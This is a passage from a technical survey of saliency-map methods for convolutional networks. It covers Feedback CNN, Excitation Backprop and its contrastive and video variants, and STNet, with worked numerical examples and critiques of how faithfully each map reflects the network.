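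The match explains why Recovering barely separates classes. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) proves that in a three-layer network with random weights and enough filters, guided backpropagation produces a map that approximates the input image whatever the target class. For each small patch of the image, the rule keeps only filters that respond to the patch and have a positive weight to the class. Each of these filters partly resembles the patch, so averaging many of them cancels their differences and leaves the patch. Another target class selects different filters, but their average is nearly the same. The plain gradient also includes filters with negative weights, so in a random network the average is noise.

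Nie and colleagues report that about a thousand 3 by 3 pixel filters are enough for a fairly accurate recovery. The theorem does not apply directly to trained networks, but they observed the same behaviour in a trained VGG-16. For a picture of a tabby cat, the guided maps hardly changed between randomly chosen target classes, while the gradient maps changed a lot.

Recovering differs from guided backpropagation because it uses the mean as its threshold, and it blocks more of the signal when the mean is positive. *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019) describes a similar extension called RectGrad, which multiplies each neuron's output by the signal arriving from above and passes that signal only if the product exceeds a threshold. At a threshold of zero, RectGrad gives the guided backpropagation map multiplied by the input image, with negative values removed. Cao and colleagues compare only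 the contribution weight with their threshold, so how active a neuron is does not affect its gate.

### From selected neurons to maps

Feedback CNN runs the two algorithms in sequence. Pruning first selects neurons for the target class in every layer. The surviving neurons in one middle layer, usually conv5_2 in VGG-16, then become the new targets. The method gives each a starting signal of 1, runs Recovering on all of them at once and sends the result back to the image. The map's value at each pixel is the sum of the absolute gradients in the three colour channels.

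Pruning therefore provides the class information, and Recovering provides the visual detail. Guided Grad-CAM similarly combines the two by multiplying a coarse class map by a guided backpropagation map. Both methods share a weakness. A neuron in conv5_2 responds to a window 164 pixels wide in a 224-pixel-wide image, so if the window contains parts of two animals, Recovering may reconstruct both. Recovering also gives every selected neuron the same starting signal, which discards how strongly each one supported the class.

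Cao and colleagues make a second map, the Summation Energy Map, from Pruning alone. They take the gradients at every ReLU that follows a convolution, enlarge each grid to the size of the image, add the grids and normalise the result. Different layers may represent different parts of an object, so the sum should cover more of it than any one layer. For example, suppose a lower layer has gradients of 0, 2, 2 and 0 along a strip, and an upper layer has two positions, with gradients of 0 and 4. Enlarging the upper layer gives 0, 0, 4 and 4, and the sum is 0, 2, 6 and 4.

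The sum is smoother than a pixel-level gradient map because most channels are in layers with coarse grids. In VGG-16, 3,072 of the 4,224 convolutional channels are in the top six convolutional layers, where the grid is at most 28 positions wide.

To test whether the summed maps fall on the right objects, Cao and colleagues used the 1,449 validation images of the VOC 2012 segmentation set, which include exact object outlines. They measured the share of each map's total that lay inside the target object. In the strip above, if the object fills the last two positions, the share is 10 out of 12, or 83%. The average share was much higher for the summed maps than for ordinary gradient maps, including in pictures with several classes. They also widened the outlines by 5 and 10 pixels, because the backward pass spreads the map slightly beyond object edges.

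It is unclear how much of this improvement comes from Pruning, because the ordinary gradient maps have neither closed gates nor a sum over layers. Summing the ungated gradients over the same layers would separate the two effects. The measure is also a poor test of how completely a map covers the object, because a map with a single bright point inside the object would score 100%.

### What the selected filters respond to

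Cao and colleagues also examined the selected neurons directly. They ran Pruning on a picture of two people, a bicycle and a car, once for each class. Each time, they ranked the 512 channels of conv5_2 by their highest remaining output and took the top five. Using Recovering, they found that the most active neurons in these channels responded to distinctive parts of the target object.

They then measured how strongly these filters responded to the 1,449 VOC images in the original network, without feedback gates. The five filters chosen for "person" responded much more strongly to pictures of people than to pictures of the other 19 classes. When testing the "person" filters on another class, Cao and colleagues left out images that also contained people, because people would have caused most of the response. A second picture, of people and bottles, gave similar results.

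This is good evidence that the filters Pruning selects also respond to the target class in pictures other than the one used to select them. Ranking channels by activity alone would have given the same five channels for the person, the bicycle and the car, so the selection used the target class. But the test started from only two pictures and did not compare Pruning with a simpler method, such as ranking channels by their output times their contribution weight.

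A strong response also does not prove that a filter causes the network to recognise the class. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) compared the activity of hidden neurons with their contributions to the output in ResNet-50, a common 50-layer classifier. They found that a highly active neuron could lower the output. They also grouped channels by their typical contributions and, separately, by their typical activity, then switched groups off. Fewer channels had to be switched off to destroy the recognition of a class when the groups were based on contributions than when they were based on activity.

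Pruning partly avoids this problem because it selects neurons by contribution weight before ranking them by activity, but it measures that weight only on the picture used for selection. The test on the 1,449 images recorded responses, so it can't show whether the same filters also supported "person" in those images.

A neuron's response to a feature can differ sharply from its effect on the network's output. In *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions*, Singh and Krishna (2026) studied a vision transformer that reconstructs radar images, which contain a grainy noise called speckle. They found 36 neurons that responded selectively to speckle, but resetting them to their values for clean images made the reconstruction slightly worse. Resetting 64 other neurons recovered 44.1% of the lost correlation with the true scene. A convolutional classifier may behave differently, but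 the experiment shows why a neuron's causal effect needs to be tested separately from its response.

The most direct test for classifiers is to switch filters off. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, removed a filter that responded to beds from an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of places. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% for youth hostels and 15% for bedrooms. Removing the five most important filters for a class lowered its accuracy by about 28% on average, while removing random filters had almost no effect. They chose those five by how much their removal lowered accuracy, so the 28% figure does not apply to filters chosen by their responses.

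Evidence on how well responses predict such damage is mixed. Zhou and colleagues found that filters responding more selectively to one class tended to cause more damage to some class when removed. In the experiments that *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) describes, this correlation had a magnitude of only about 0.22, and many highly selective neurons were unimportant. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) notes that redundancy complicates the interpretation, because other neurons may compensate for the one removed. Leavitt and Morcos discouraged class selectivity during training and found that networks did not need to learn it in order to work, as *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes.

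Cao and colleagues show what their selected filters detect, but not how much the original network relies on them, because they did not remove the filters from that network and measure the effect on classification.

### Segmentation from image labels

The most demanding test of the maps was semantic segmentation, which assigns every pixel to an object class or to the background. Cao and colleagues trained VGG-16 only with labels for whole images, such as "contains a horse", without object outlines. For each predicted class, they added the summed map to the map from Pruning and Recovering. They then fitted the result to superpixels, small regions that follow the edges in the picture, and used another algorithm, saliency cut, to separate the object from its surroundings.

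On the VOC 2012 validation images, Feedback CNN's mean overlap with the true regions was 47.4% across the 20 object classes and the background, compared with 36.6% for the best of five earlier methods. It gave the best result for 16 of the 20 object classes, while earlier methods were better on bicycles, tables, people and potted plants. It did well on sheep (65.9%) and cats (65.1%) but poorly on chairs (20.6%) and tables (23.7%). Its maps also had lower box error than earlier methods and did better in the pointing game.

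The segmentation score measures the whole procedure, including the superpixels and saliency cut. Cao and colleagues blame saliency cut for several failures in which the maps looked reasonable, but they give no score for the maps alone. The advantage over earlier methods is large, though it is hard to say how much of it comes from feedback.

Weakly supervised segmentation has since improved greatly. *DiCLIP* (2026) reaches 78.8% on the same validation set using image labels. It also uses CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, and a diffusion model that generates images. *CRF Loss is How Networks Should Learn Boundaries in Weakly Supervised Segmentation* (2026) reports 81.1%, using a larger training set of 10,582 images. Feedback CNN used a much smaller source of knowledge, so the difference in scores does not reflect the quality of its maps alone.

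### Classes that are not in the picture

Feedback CNN also produces a map when the target class is absent. Cao and colleagues explain that almost every class node gives a nonzero response to any picture, so some patterns in the picture will contribute to that response. If the target is "zebra" and the picture contains no zebra, Pruning still selects the neurons that contribute most to the "zebra" response.

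In the small network above, another class might have the score h₂ − h₁, which is −2 for the same picture. This equals x₁ − x₂ in terms of the lower neurons, so Pruning closes x₂. That lowers h₁ to 1 and leaves h₂ at 2. Pruning then closes h₁, and the score rises to 2, which was the first class's score in the original network. The gated score therefore cannot show which class is present.

Unless all the contribution weights in a layer are equal, some are above their mean, so the mean threshold selects some neurons even if every weight is negative. Normalising the map then puts weak and strong evidence on the same scale, which hides how weak the evidence was.

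Cao and colleagues consider this behaviour useful because it can reveal what led a network to a prediction, "no matter the prediction is right or wrong, weak or strong". If a classifier mistakes a striped sofa for a zebra, a map for "zebra" may well highlight the stripes. To interpret the map, a user also needs the original class score, which shows whether "zebra" had any serious support before Pruning removed the evidence against it.

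## Excitation Backprop: passing probability down the excitatory connections

Excitation Backprop divides one unit of probability among the neurons that support the target class, layer by layer from the top, and leaves every neuron's output unchanged. Zhang, Lin and colleagues designed it to find named objects in crowded pictures, in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016). They adapted the idea from Selective Tuning, an older model of human vision, by replacing the definite winners in each layer with random draws. Because the method involves no search, it produces a map in one backward pass, while Feedback CNN, which changes the network until the class score rises, takes 10 to 50 rounds.

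### A random walk from the class to the image

The method amounts to a random walk that starts at the target class. At each step, the walk moves to one of the neurons that feed the current one. A neuron has a good chance of being next if its output is high and its weight to the current neuron is large and positive. If the weight is negative, it has no chance. Zhang and colleagues call connections with negative weights inhibitory and the rest excitatory, and they call each neuron on the walk a winner. If neuron i is the current winner, the probability that neuron j comes next is

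P(j | i) = xⱼ wⱼᵢ / Σₖ xₖ wₖᵢ if wⱼᵢ ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise.

Here xⱼ is the output of neuron j, wⱼᵢ is its weight to neuron i, and the sum covers only the excitatory inputs of neuron i. Suppose three hidden neurons have outputs of 1, 2 and 4, and their weights to the target class are 2, 1 and −3. The two excitatory inputs contribute 2 each, so the probabilities are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.

The walk can reach a neuron by several routes. Its total chance of being a winner is its marginal winning probability, which adds up the routes:

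P(j) = Σᵢ P(j | i) P(i)

The sum runs over all the neurons that j feeds. The target class starts with a probability of 1, and the formula gives the probabilities in each lower layer in turn, so no random sampling is needed. The starting probability can also be split between classes, such as half on "dog" and half on "cat". The result is then the average of the two separate maps, because each step is linear in its input probabilities.

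Excitation backprop uses the same positive-only rule as relevance propagation with α = 1 and β = 0. Bach and colleagues start from the class score, whereas Zhang and colleagues start from 1, stop before reaching the image, and add a subtraction step that makes the map more specific to the class.

The rule assumes that no neuron has a negative output, since that could produce a negative probability. ReLU guarantees this. The rule also assumes that a higher output means more confidence that the pattern the neuron detects is present. For activation functions that can go below zero but have a fixed minimum, such as tanh with its minimum of −1, Zhang and colleagues propose shifting the outputs so that none is negative. As a side effect, a tanh neuron with an output of 0 then counts as 1 and can win.

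### The calculation for one layer

The example needs one more layer to produce a map. Suppose an elephant stands on the left of the picture and a zebra on the right, and the target class is "elephant". One lower neuron covers each side, with an output of 1 on the left and 2 on the right. These two neurons feed the three from before:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight from the left neuron | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
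| Weight from the right neuron | 0.25 | 0.75 | 2 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Weight to "elephant" | 2 | 1 | −3 |
| Winning probability | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Zhang and colleagues compute all the winning probabilities of the next layer down in five steps:

1. Set the layer's negative weights to zero. There are none between these two layers.
2. Run the layer forwards with the remaining weights, which gives each upper neuron's total excitatory input: 1, 2 and 4.
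3. Divide each upper neuron's winning probability by that total: 0.5, 0.25 and 0.
4. Send these numbers back down through the same weights. The left neuron receives 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.375, and the right neuron receives 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.3125.
5. Multiply by the lower neurons' own outputs, which gives 0.375 on the left and 0.625 on the right.

Fully connected layers and average pooling follow the same steps. A ReLU has only one input, so the probability passes through it unchanged. In max-pooling, all the probability goes to the neuron that had the maximum value in the forward pass. Zhang and colleagues ignore the contrast normalisation in older networks. Steps 2 and 4 take most of the time, so each layer takes about twice as long as in an ordinary backward pass, but the calculation usually stops at an intermediate layer.

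One reason to stop early is that the lowest layer breaks the first assumption, because these networks subtract the average colour from each picture, which leaves some pixel values negative. The choice of stopping layer also affects the map, since neurons in high layers cover large areas but locate them poorly, while those in low layers pick out small features precisely. Zhang and colleagues used held-out images to choose the fourth pooling layer of VGG-16 and the second of GoogLeNet. They add up the probabilities of all channels at each position and enlarge the resulting grid to the size of the picture.

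### Subtracting the map for "not that class"

In the example, the map for "elephant" is higher on the zebra. Both winning neurons receive some of their input from the right side, where the lower neuron is more active. Zhang and colleagues show the same problem in a real photograph of the two animals, where the map for "elephant" also highlights the zebra.

Their remedy is to imagine a second output unit, "not elephant", whose weights are those of "elephant" with the signs reversed. In the example these are −2, −1 and 3, so neuron 3 wins with a probability of 1. All of its input comes from the right, which makes the map for "not elephant" 0 on the left and 1 on the right. The contrastive map is the difference between the two maps:

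| | Left (elephant) | Right (zebra) |
|---|---|---|
| Map for "elephant" | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| Map for "not elephant" | 0 | 1 |
| Difference | 0.375 | −0.375 |
| Contrastive map, cut at zero | 0.375 | 0 |

The highest point is now on the elephant. Because the steps are linear, the subtraction can take place just below the output, and one pass carries the result down:

contrastive map = p₀ (T₁ − T̄₁) T₂ … Tₙ, with negative values set to zero at the end

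Here p₀ is the starting probability, each T is the table of conditional probabilities for one layer, and T̄₁ is the top layer's table computed with the signs of the weights reversed. In the example, the pass starts with 0.5, 0.5 and −1 at the three hidden neurons and ends with 0.375 and −0.375.

The method distinguishes evidence for the class from evidence against it only at the top layer. Below that, it computes both maps with the same positive-only rule, which matters when researchers test whether such maps depend on what the network has learned.

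The two maps each sum to one if no probability is lost, so their difference sums to zero. Unless the maps are identical, the difference must be positive somewhere, even if the target class is absent. The maps also don't show how strong the opposing evidence is. The class score in the example is 2 + 2 − 12 = −8, which is strong evidence against an elephant. If the third weight were −0.1 instead of −3, the score would be 3.6, yet neither the plain nor the contrastive map would change. As with Feedback CNN, a user has to check the class score as well.

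In a network with global average pooling, the contrastive map at the last convolutional layer differs from the class activation map only in scaling. CAM adds up positive and negative contributions as they are, whereas the contrastive map first divides each group by its own total. The earlier CAM example had 4 and 0 in the top row and −1 and −1 in the bottom row. Before the cut at zero, the contrastive version has 1 and 0 in the top row and −0.5 and −0.5 in the bottom row. Unlike CAM, Excitation Backprop can continue to lower layers, which have finer grids.

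### Why the subtraction needs normalised maps

Zhang and colleagues tested the parts of the method on a difficult subset of PASCAL VOC 2007, in which the target objects cover less than a quarter of the image and at least one other class is present. They used GoogLeNet and scored each map with the pointing game, in which always choosing the centre of the image gives 42.6%.

| Method | Without subtraction | With subtraction |
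|---|---|---|
| Excitation Backprop | 60.4% | 72.3% |
| The same, with no normalisation | not given | 41.6% |
| The same, normalising only the two finished maps | not given | 58.1% |
| Deconvolution | 49.4% | 67.7% |
| CAM | 61.9% | 61.9% |
| Gradient map | 61.4% | no map |

Without normalisation, the subtraction did slightly worse than pointing at the centre. The elephant example shows how this can happen. If the third weight is −0.1 and each step passes on raw contributions instead of shares, the map for "elephant" is 2 on the elephant and 4 on the zebra, and the map for "not elephant" is 0 and 1.6. The difference is 2 and 2.4, so the peak stays on the zebra because the second map, though it has the right shape, is too small to move it.

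Scaling both finished maps to a total of one solves that problem, but the accuracy, 58.1%, is still lower than that of the plain map without subtraction. Without normalisation inside the network, neurons with large inputs pass on too much. In the example, neurons 1 and 2 are equally likely to win, but neuron 2 would send down twice as much because its total input is 2 instead of 1. These distortions multiply over many layers, and scaling the final map cannot undo them.

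Subtraction doesn't help gradient maps. Negating the top-layer weights reverses the sign of every derivative but leaves its absolute value unchanged, so the difference between the two maps is zero everywhere. CAM keeps the signs, so its map for "not elephant" is the negative of its map for "elephant", and subtracting it doubles every value without moving the peak.

Deconvolution blocks negative signals during the backward pass, so its two maps differ. Zhang and colleagues tested an improved version from Springenberg and colleagues, apparently guided backpropagation, whose maps hardly change with the target class. That makes the 18-point gain less surprising. If both maps mostly reproduce the image, subtracting one from the other removes what they share and leaves the small part that depends on the class. The procedure needs two backward passes, and each map must be scaled to sum to one before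 the subtraction.

Contrastive deconvolution also did better than plain Excitation Backprop, by 67.7% to 60.4%. So much of the method's success in crowded pictures comes from the subtraction, and the winning probabilities help partly by making the subtraction work well. The subtraction makes it harder to outline a single large object. It usually leaves only the most distinctive part of the object, and the plain map has a much lower box error.

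### How much the choice of layer matters

Zhang and colleagues also took maps from three layers of GoogLeNet, with grids 56, 14 and 7 positions wide. The contrastive maps lost only a little accuracy at the coarsest layer, mainly because of its low resolution. Gradient maps and deconvolution worked about equally well at the two finer layers but produced no meaningful maps at the coarsest.

GoogLeNet applies global average pooling to that last layer, so all neurons in a channel have the same contribution weight, and a map made from these weights alone is flat. Excitation Backprop multiplies each weight by the neuron's output, which varies with position. Multiplying the gradient by the output would presumably have helped the gradient map too, so the result is stronger evidence for using the neurons' outputs than for the probability rule.

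### Finding phrases with an 18,000-tag classifier

A classifier with a large vocabulary can locate much more than the 20 classes of PASCAL VOC. Zhang and colleagues collected about 17 million small pictures from a stock-photo website and kept the 18,157 most frequent tags. They removed duplicates, pictures with fewer than five tags, and pictures with tags in alphabetical order, because the other tag lists were roughly ordered by relevance. This left about 6 million pictures, and they trained GoogLeNet to predict the first five tags of each, without any location labels.

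They then tested the classifier on 1,000 pictures from Flickr30k Entities, a dataset in which people have linked the noun phrases in captions to boxes in the pictures. For a phrase such as "red hat", the method makes a map for each word and averages them. Another program proposes 500 segments of the picture, and each segment gets the score

f(R) = S / A^γ

where S is the sum of the map inside segment R, A is its area, and γ controls the penalty for size. With γ = 0.5, a segment that holds 0.4 of the map in 100 pixels scores 0.04, and one that holds 0.6 in 400 pixels scores 0.03. The smaller segment ranks first although it holds less of the map. The best segments become boxes.

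The comparison included a supervised method, CCA, which was trained on the bounding boxes in Flickr30k Entities. CCA used region proposals from a different program, EdgeBoxes, so Zhang and colleagues ran the contrastive maps with EdgeBoxes too. The last column covers boxes smaller than a quarter of the image.

| Method | Proposals | Correct with one box | Correct within five boxes | Small boxes, one box |
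|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | MCG | 24.3% | 49.6% | 7.6% |
| CAM | MCG | 21.7% | 47.1% | 6.5% |
| Plain Excitation Backprop | MCG | 28.5% | 52.7% | 15.0% |
| Contrastive Excitation Backprop | MCG | 26.2% | 54.3% | 21.2% |
| Contrastive Excitation Backprop | EdgeBoxes | 27.0% | 49.9% | 18.4% |
| CCA (supervised) | EdgeBoxes | 25.2% | 50.3% | 21.8% |

With the same proposals, the contrastive maps roughly match the supervised method, CCA, though they do worse on small boxes. When the top five boxes count, the maps are better on animals (65.1% against 57.0%), vehicles and musical instruments, the three rarest groups in the dataset, while CCA is better on clothing and body parts. Supervised learning does worse when there are few annotated examples, but millions of loosely tagged photographs can include plenty of animals and vehicles.

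Whether the plain or the contrastive map works better again depends on the size of the object. The plain map was better overall when only one box counted, but the contrastive map was clearly better for small objects. The difference between the two contrastive rows shows that the score for the whole procedure also depends on the proposals.

### Highlighting the faucet instead of the sink

The maps sometimes highlight a different object that often appears with the target. In one picture, the contrastive map for "sink" highlights the faucet, and in another the map for "skis" highlights the ski poles. Zhang and colleagues present these as typical failures and attribute them to co-occurrence. Photographs of sinks usually contain faucets, so training can give neurons that respond to faucets a positive weight to "sink".

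If that explanation is right, the maps fail to localise objects but may still be faithful to the network, like the map that highlighted water for "boat". Zhang and colleagues treat a similar result from a separate network, the classifier with 18,000 tags, as informative rather than wrong. In a family photograph, the map for "couple" covers the two adults, while the map for "father" concentrates on the child, apparently because the classifier recognises fathers largely by the presence of children.

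A faulty backward rule could also put the peak on a nearby object, so confirming the explanation would again require covering the faucet and measuring the score for "sink". Bargal and Zunino describe a similar test for ski poles. Their method, D-RISE, covers random parts of a picture and records how much an object detector's output changes. They found that the detector used ski poles when detecting skis. The detector was a different network, so this does not prove that GoogLeNet's map was faithful, but it makes the co-occurrence explanation more plausible.

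### Videos and captions

*Excitation Backprop for RNNs* (Bargal, Zunino et al., 2017) extended the method to networks that process video one frame at a time. In the paper's main example, VGG-16 processes each frame and passes the results to an LSTM, a recurrent layer that carries information from one frame to the next and classifies the action at the end. The backward pass starts at the final classification, runs back through the LSTM to every earlier frame, and then down through VGG-16.

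A standard LSTM uses tanh, which can give negative outputs. Bargal and colleagues replaced it with ReLU and found similar performance. The maps therefore describe a network modified to suit the method. They also had to normalise the maps by their total over all frames and positions, because if each frame's map summed to one, a frame without the action would count as much as a frame full of it.

The contrastive version subtracts the normalised map for "not that action", which gives some frames a negative total. To find when an action happens, the procedure starts at the frame with the highest total and extends the window in both directions until it reaches a frame with a negative total. For example, if four frames have totals of −0.3, 0.1, 0.4 and −0.2, the window covers the second and third.

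The plain and contrastive versions were good at different things. Bargal and colleagues ran the pointing game on about 3,000 videos from UCF101, a collection of short clips of human actions, using boxes around the people performing the action.

| Method | Each frame separately | Through the recurrent network |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Excitation Backprop | 55.8% | 61.5% |
| Contrastive Excitation Backprop | 37.0% | 39.1% |
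| Ordinary backpropagation | 37.3% | 39.2% |

The contrastive maps missed the people because they highlighted whatever distinguished the action from others, such as the waves for surfing and the hoop for a basketball dunk. A standing person looks much the same in many actions, so does little to distinguish them. The low score is therefore partly due to using boxes around people as the standard, and the contrastive map may describe the classifier's evidence better than the plain one.

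Contrastive maps were better than plain maps at locating an action in time. Bargal and colleagues joined clips of two different actions and looked for one of them. When the action lasted 65 frames and its length was known, average precision was 73.5% for contrastive maps, 56.3% for plain maps and 47.7% for a method based on the class probability in each frame. When the action lasted 11 frames, average precision for contrastive maps fell to 15.5% if the length was known and 4.1% if it was unknown.

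On real, uncut videos the advantage mostly disappeared. The frame with the highest contrastive total fell within the action 65.1% of the time, compared with 65.8% for the frame with the highest class probability and 57.3% for a random frame. Combining the two signals raised the figure to 77.4%, so the maps contained information that the probabilities lacked.

Bargal and colleagues also traced single words of a generated caption back to the image. On Flickr30k Entities, the map's peak fell inside the correct box for 51.2% of noun phrases, compared with 50.1% for an earlier method that tests image regions one at a time and 49.2% for always choosing the image centre. The small margin over the centre is weak evidence that the maps follow individual words. Excitation Backprop has a clearer advantage in speed. It needs a single backward pass, while the earlier method needs 64 forward passes through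 the recurrent part of the network for each word.

Winning probabilities can also guide training. Dropout, a standard technique, switches off random neurons during training so that a network does not rely too much on any of them. Bargal and Zunino describe Excitation Dropout, which is more likely to switch off neurons with high winning probabilities. The network then has to learn other ways to reach the same answer. On several image and video datasets, this improved accuracy by 1 to 5% over ordinary dropout and other variants. The networks were also more robust when neurons were later removed permanently.

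### Face matching and residual networks

Face recognition puts the contrastive map under more strain, because all faces share the same layout. Williford, May and Byrne (2020), in *Explainable Face Recognition*, wanted to show why a system matches a photograph to one person and not to a similar-looking one. Such a system has no fixed list of classes. It turns each face into a vector and compares distances, so they started the backward pass from a triplet loss:

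L = max(0, ‖p − m‖² − ‖p − n‖² + α)

Here p is the vector for the photograph, m for another picture of the same person, n for a picture of someone else, and α is a margin. The loss is small when p is much closer to m than to n.

The contrastive maps were often noisy. With a 101-layer residual network, Williford and colleagues found that they were unstable and sometimes highlighted the background, which they call a known challenge of the method. A likely reason is that two similar faces produce nearly the same map, so subtracting one from the other removes almost everything and may leave mostly noise.

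One response, truncated contrastive Excitation Backprop, keeps the contrastive map only where the plain map is also high. This removes stray spots in the background but cannot correct errors within the face. Williford and colleagues instead proposed subtree Excitation Backprop, which computes the derivative of the triplet loss for every neuron in the network and selects the neurons with the largest positive values. It then runs plain Excitation Backprop from each selected neuron and averages the maps, weighted by the derivatives. The gradient shows which neurons help identify the matching person, and the positive-only rule finds the region that activated each one.

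They tested the methods on 3,648 sets of pictures in which they had digitally altered one feature, such as the nose or eyebrows, until the network identified the face as a different person. Only the altered region could explain the change, so it served as the correct answer. Subtree Excitation Backprop and a second new method, which covers parts of the face, did far better than the earlier versions. This test comes closer to measuring faithfulness than the pointing game does, because the correct region depends on the network's own response.

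Residual networks raise a further difficulty because they add each block's input to its output through a skip connection. Facebook's *Source code for torchray.attribution.excitation_backprop* divides the backward signal between the two in proportion to their values, but the block's output has not yet passed through a ReLU and can be negative. If the input is 3 and the block's output is −2, the sum is 1 and the shares are 3 and −2. These shares are not probabilities, and they grow without limit as the sum approaches zero, just like the shares in the basic rule of relevance propagation. The code also passes signals through batch normalisation unchanged. This layer rescales each channel, and a negative scale turns excitatory connections into inhibitory ones, a change that the backward rule misses.

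*Extended excitation backprop with gradient weighting* (Wang, Kannappan and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to negative outputs in order to match photographs to facial composites, which are likenesses of suspects drawn from witnesses' descriptions. The original rule excludes a neuron with an output of −2 and a weight of −1.5, although their product, 3, raises the activity of the neuron above. The extended rule counts every connection that makes a positive output more positive or a negative output more negative. It also multiplies each neuron's output by the size of its gradient if the two have the same sign, and otherwise sets the output to zero. This weighting brings in information about both the matching and the non-matching face, so the method does not need a separate subtraction.

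Wang and colleagues compared the extended method with seven others on two networks and two datasets. In one test, they replaced pixels of the composite with those of a non-matching face, starting with the pixels the map ranked lowest. If the map is accurate, the network should keep recognising the right person until the replacement reaches the pixels that matter. The other test used digitally altered features, as Williford and colleagues did. The extended method did best in most cases on both tests.

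## STNet: keeping only the winning connections in each layer

STNet (Selective Tuning of Convolutional Networks) sends a signal from the target class down towards the image through only the strongest connections in each layer. It is named after the 1990s model of vision that also inspired Excitation Backprop. Unlike Excitation Backprop, STNet keeps that model's rule that each connection either wins or is dropped.

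### The Selective Tuning model

In *Modeling visual attention via selective tuning*, Tsotsos, Culhane and colleagues (1995) treated vision as a search problem and proposed that attention makes the search efficient. Neurons at the top of a layered network take input from large, overlapping areas of the image, so one object can excite several of them, and a strong response is not enough to locate its cause exactly. In *Attending to visual motion*, Tsotsos, Liu and colleagues (2005) argued that an upward pass alone therefore cannot determine an object's position and extent, and that vision also needs a pass back down.

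The downward pass starts with the most active neurons in the top layer. The inputs to these neurons compete, and the model keeps the connections from the region that responds most strongly and inhibits the rest. It repeats this step for the winning inputs in each layer down to the image. This leaves a narrow path of connections from the top of the network to the object that activated the top neurons.

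A competition can have several winners. The leading group contains every neuron whose response is within a margin θ of the largest, and the strongest connected region in that group wins. For example, if θ is 2 and the responses are 10, 9 and 5, the group contains the first two neurons.

As the inhibition removes inputs, the neurons above recompute their responses, until the winner at the top responds as if its object stood on a blank background. *Attentional Modulation and Selection* (Rothenstein and Tsotsos, 2014) contrasts this with the Neocognitron, an earlier network that also traced connections downwards but reset every top neuron except the most active one. Selective Tuning inhibits only the inputs of winning neurons, so the unattended parts of the scene do not disappear.

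### Three stages at each active neuron

*STNet* (Biparva and Tsotsos, 2017) applied this idea to ImageNet-trained versions of AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet without changing their weights. The output neuron for the target class starts with a signal of 1. STNet then works down the network and runs three stages at every neuron that has received some of the signal. It does not recompute responses, so every neuron keeps its original output.

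All three stages use the contributions of the neuron's inputs. If input j has output xⱼ and weight wⱼ, its contribution is sⱼ = xⱼwⱼ.

**Pruning** keeps the inputs whose contributions are close to the largest:

sⱼ ≥ s_max − θ

In Selective Tuning, θ depends on the task. STNet calculates it separately for each neuron with an "activity preserving" algorithm:

1. Add up all the contributions that are zero or negative.
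2. Add the positive contributions to this total one at a time, until it reaches a tiny positive number ε.
3. Use the last contribution added as the lower limit, so that θ is the distance from this limit to the largest contribution.

Biparva and Tsotsos do not say in what order to add the positive contributions, but the algorithm preserves the neuron's activity only if it starts with the smallest. The small positive contributions then cancel the negative ones, and the remaining contributions add up to at least the neuron's original total (apart from ε and the bias). This fits Biparva's later description in *Top-Down Selection in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), where pruning either retains or increases the activity.

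**Grouping** makes a stricter selection. In a convolutional layer, it divides the remaining inputs into connected regions, counting diagonal neighbours as connected, and keeps the region R with the highest value of

α Σ sⱼ + (1 − α) |R|

The sum covers the contributions in the region, |R| is the number of inputs in it, and α sets the balance between strength and size. Fully connected layers have no positions, so STNet keeps contributions that are unusually large:

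sⱼ > μ + kσ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the contributions that remain after pruning. STNet lowers k from 3 to −3 in steps of 1, stopping when at least one input passes. It can then loosen the limit by subtracting a fixed offset from k.

**Normalisation** divides the neuron's signal g among the remaining inputs in proportion to their contributions:

input j receives g × sⱼ / Σ sᵢ

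An input that feeds several active neurons adds up what it receives from each. This is the positive-only rule, restricted to the winners.

### A worked example

Suppose a neuron with a signal of 1 has nine inputs in a three-by-three grid:

| | Contributions | After pruning | After grouping | Signal passed down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 8, 7, −2 | 8, 7, 0 | 8, 7, 0 | 0.40, 0.35, 0 |
| Middle row | 5, −3, 1 | 5, 0, 0 | 5, 0, 0 | 0.25, 0, 0 |
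| Bottom row | −1, 2, 9 | 0, 0, 9 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The contributions total 26. The negative ones sum to −6, and adding 1, 2 and 5 brings the sum to 2, so the lower limit is 5 and θ is 9 − 5 = 4. Four inputs remain, and their contributions total 29. If the sum had started with the largest contribution, it would have stopped after one step and kept only the 9.

The survivors form two regions. With α = 0.2, the value Biparva and Tsotsos use, the region of three inputs scores 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 3 = 6.4, and the single input in the corner scores 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6. Grouping therefore removes the largest contribution because it is isolated. Excitation Backprop would give that input 9/32 (28%) of the signal.

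The three final winners contribute 20, less than the neuron's total of 26. Pruning preserves the neuron's activity, but this is no longer guaranteed after grouping, which produces a compact region.

Grouping also depends on the scale of the contributions, because it adds a strength to a count. Suppose two neighbouring inputs contribute 3 in total and a separate input contributes 6. The pair wins by 2.2 to 2.0. Doubling the weights into the neuron and halving the weights applied to its output leaves the class scores unchanged, but it doubles the contributions, so the single input now wins by 3.2 to 2.8. Two networks with identical outputs for every image can therefore produce different STNet maps. Excitation Backprop avoids this problem because it uses only ratios.

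For example, a fully connected layer might have eight contributions of 2, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 7 and 9, with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. None exceeds the limit at k = 3 or k = 2, and only the 9 does at k = 1. An offset of 2 lowers k from 1 to −1, which keeps everything except the 2. The offset can therefore undo most of the selection, though it matters less when the largest of several thousand contributions is far above the mean.

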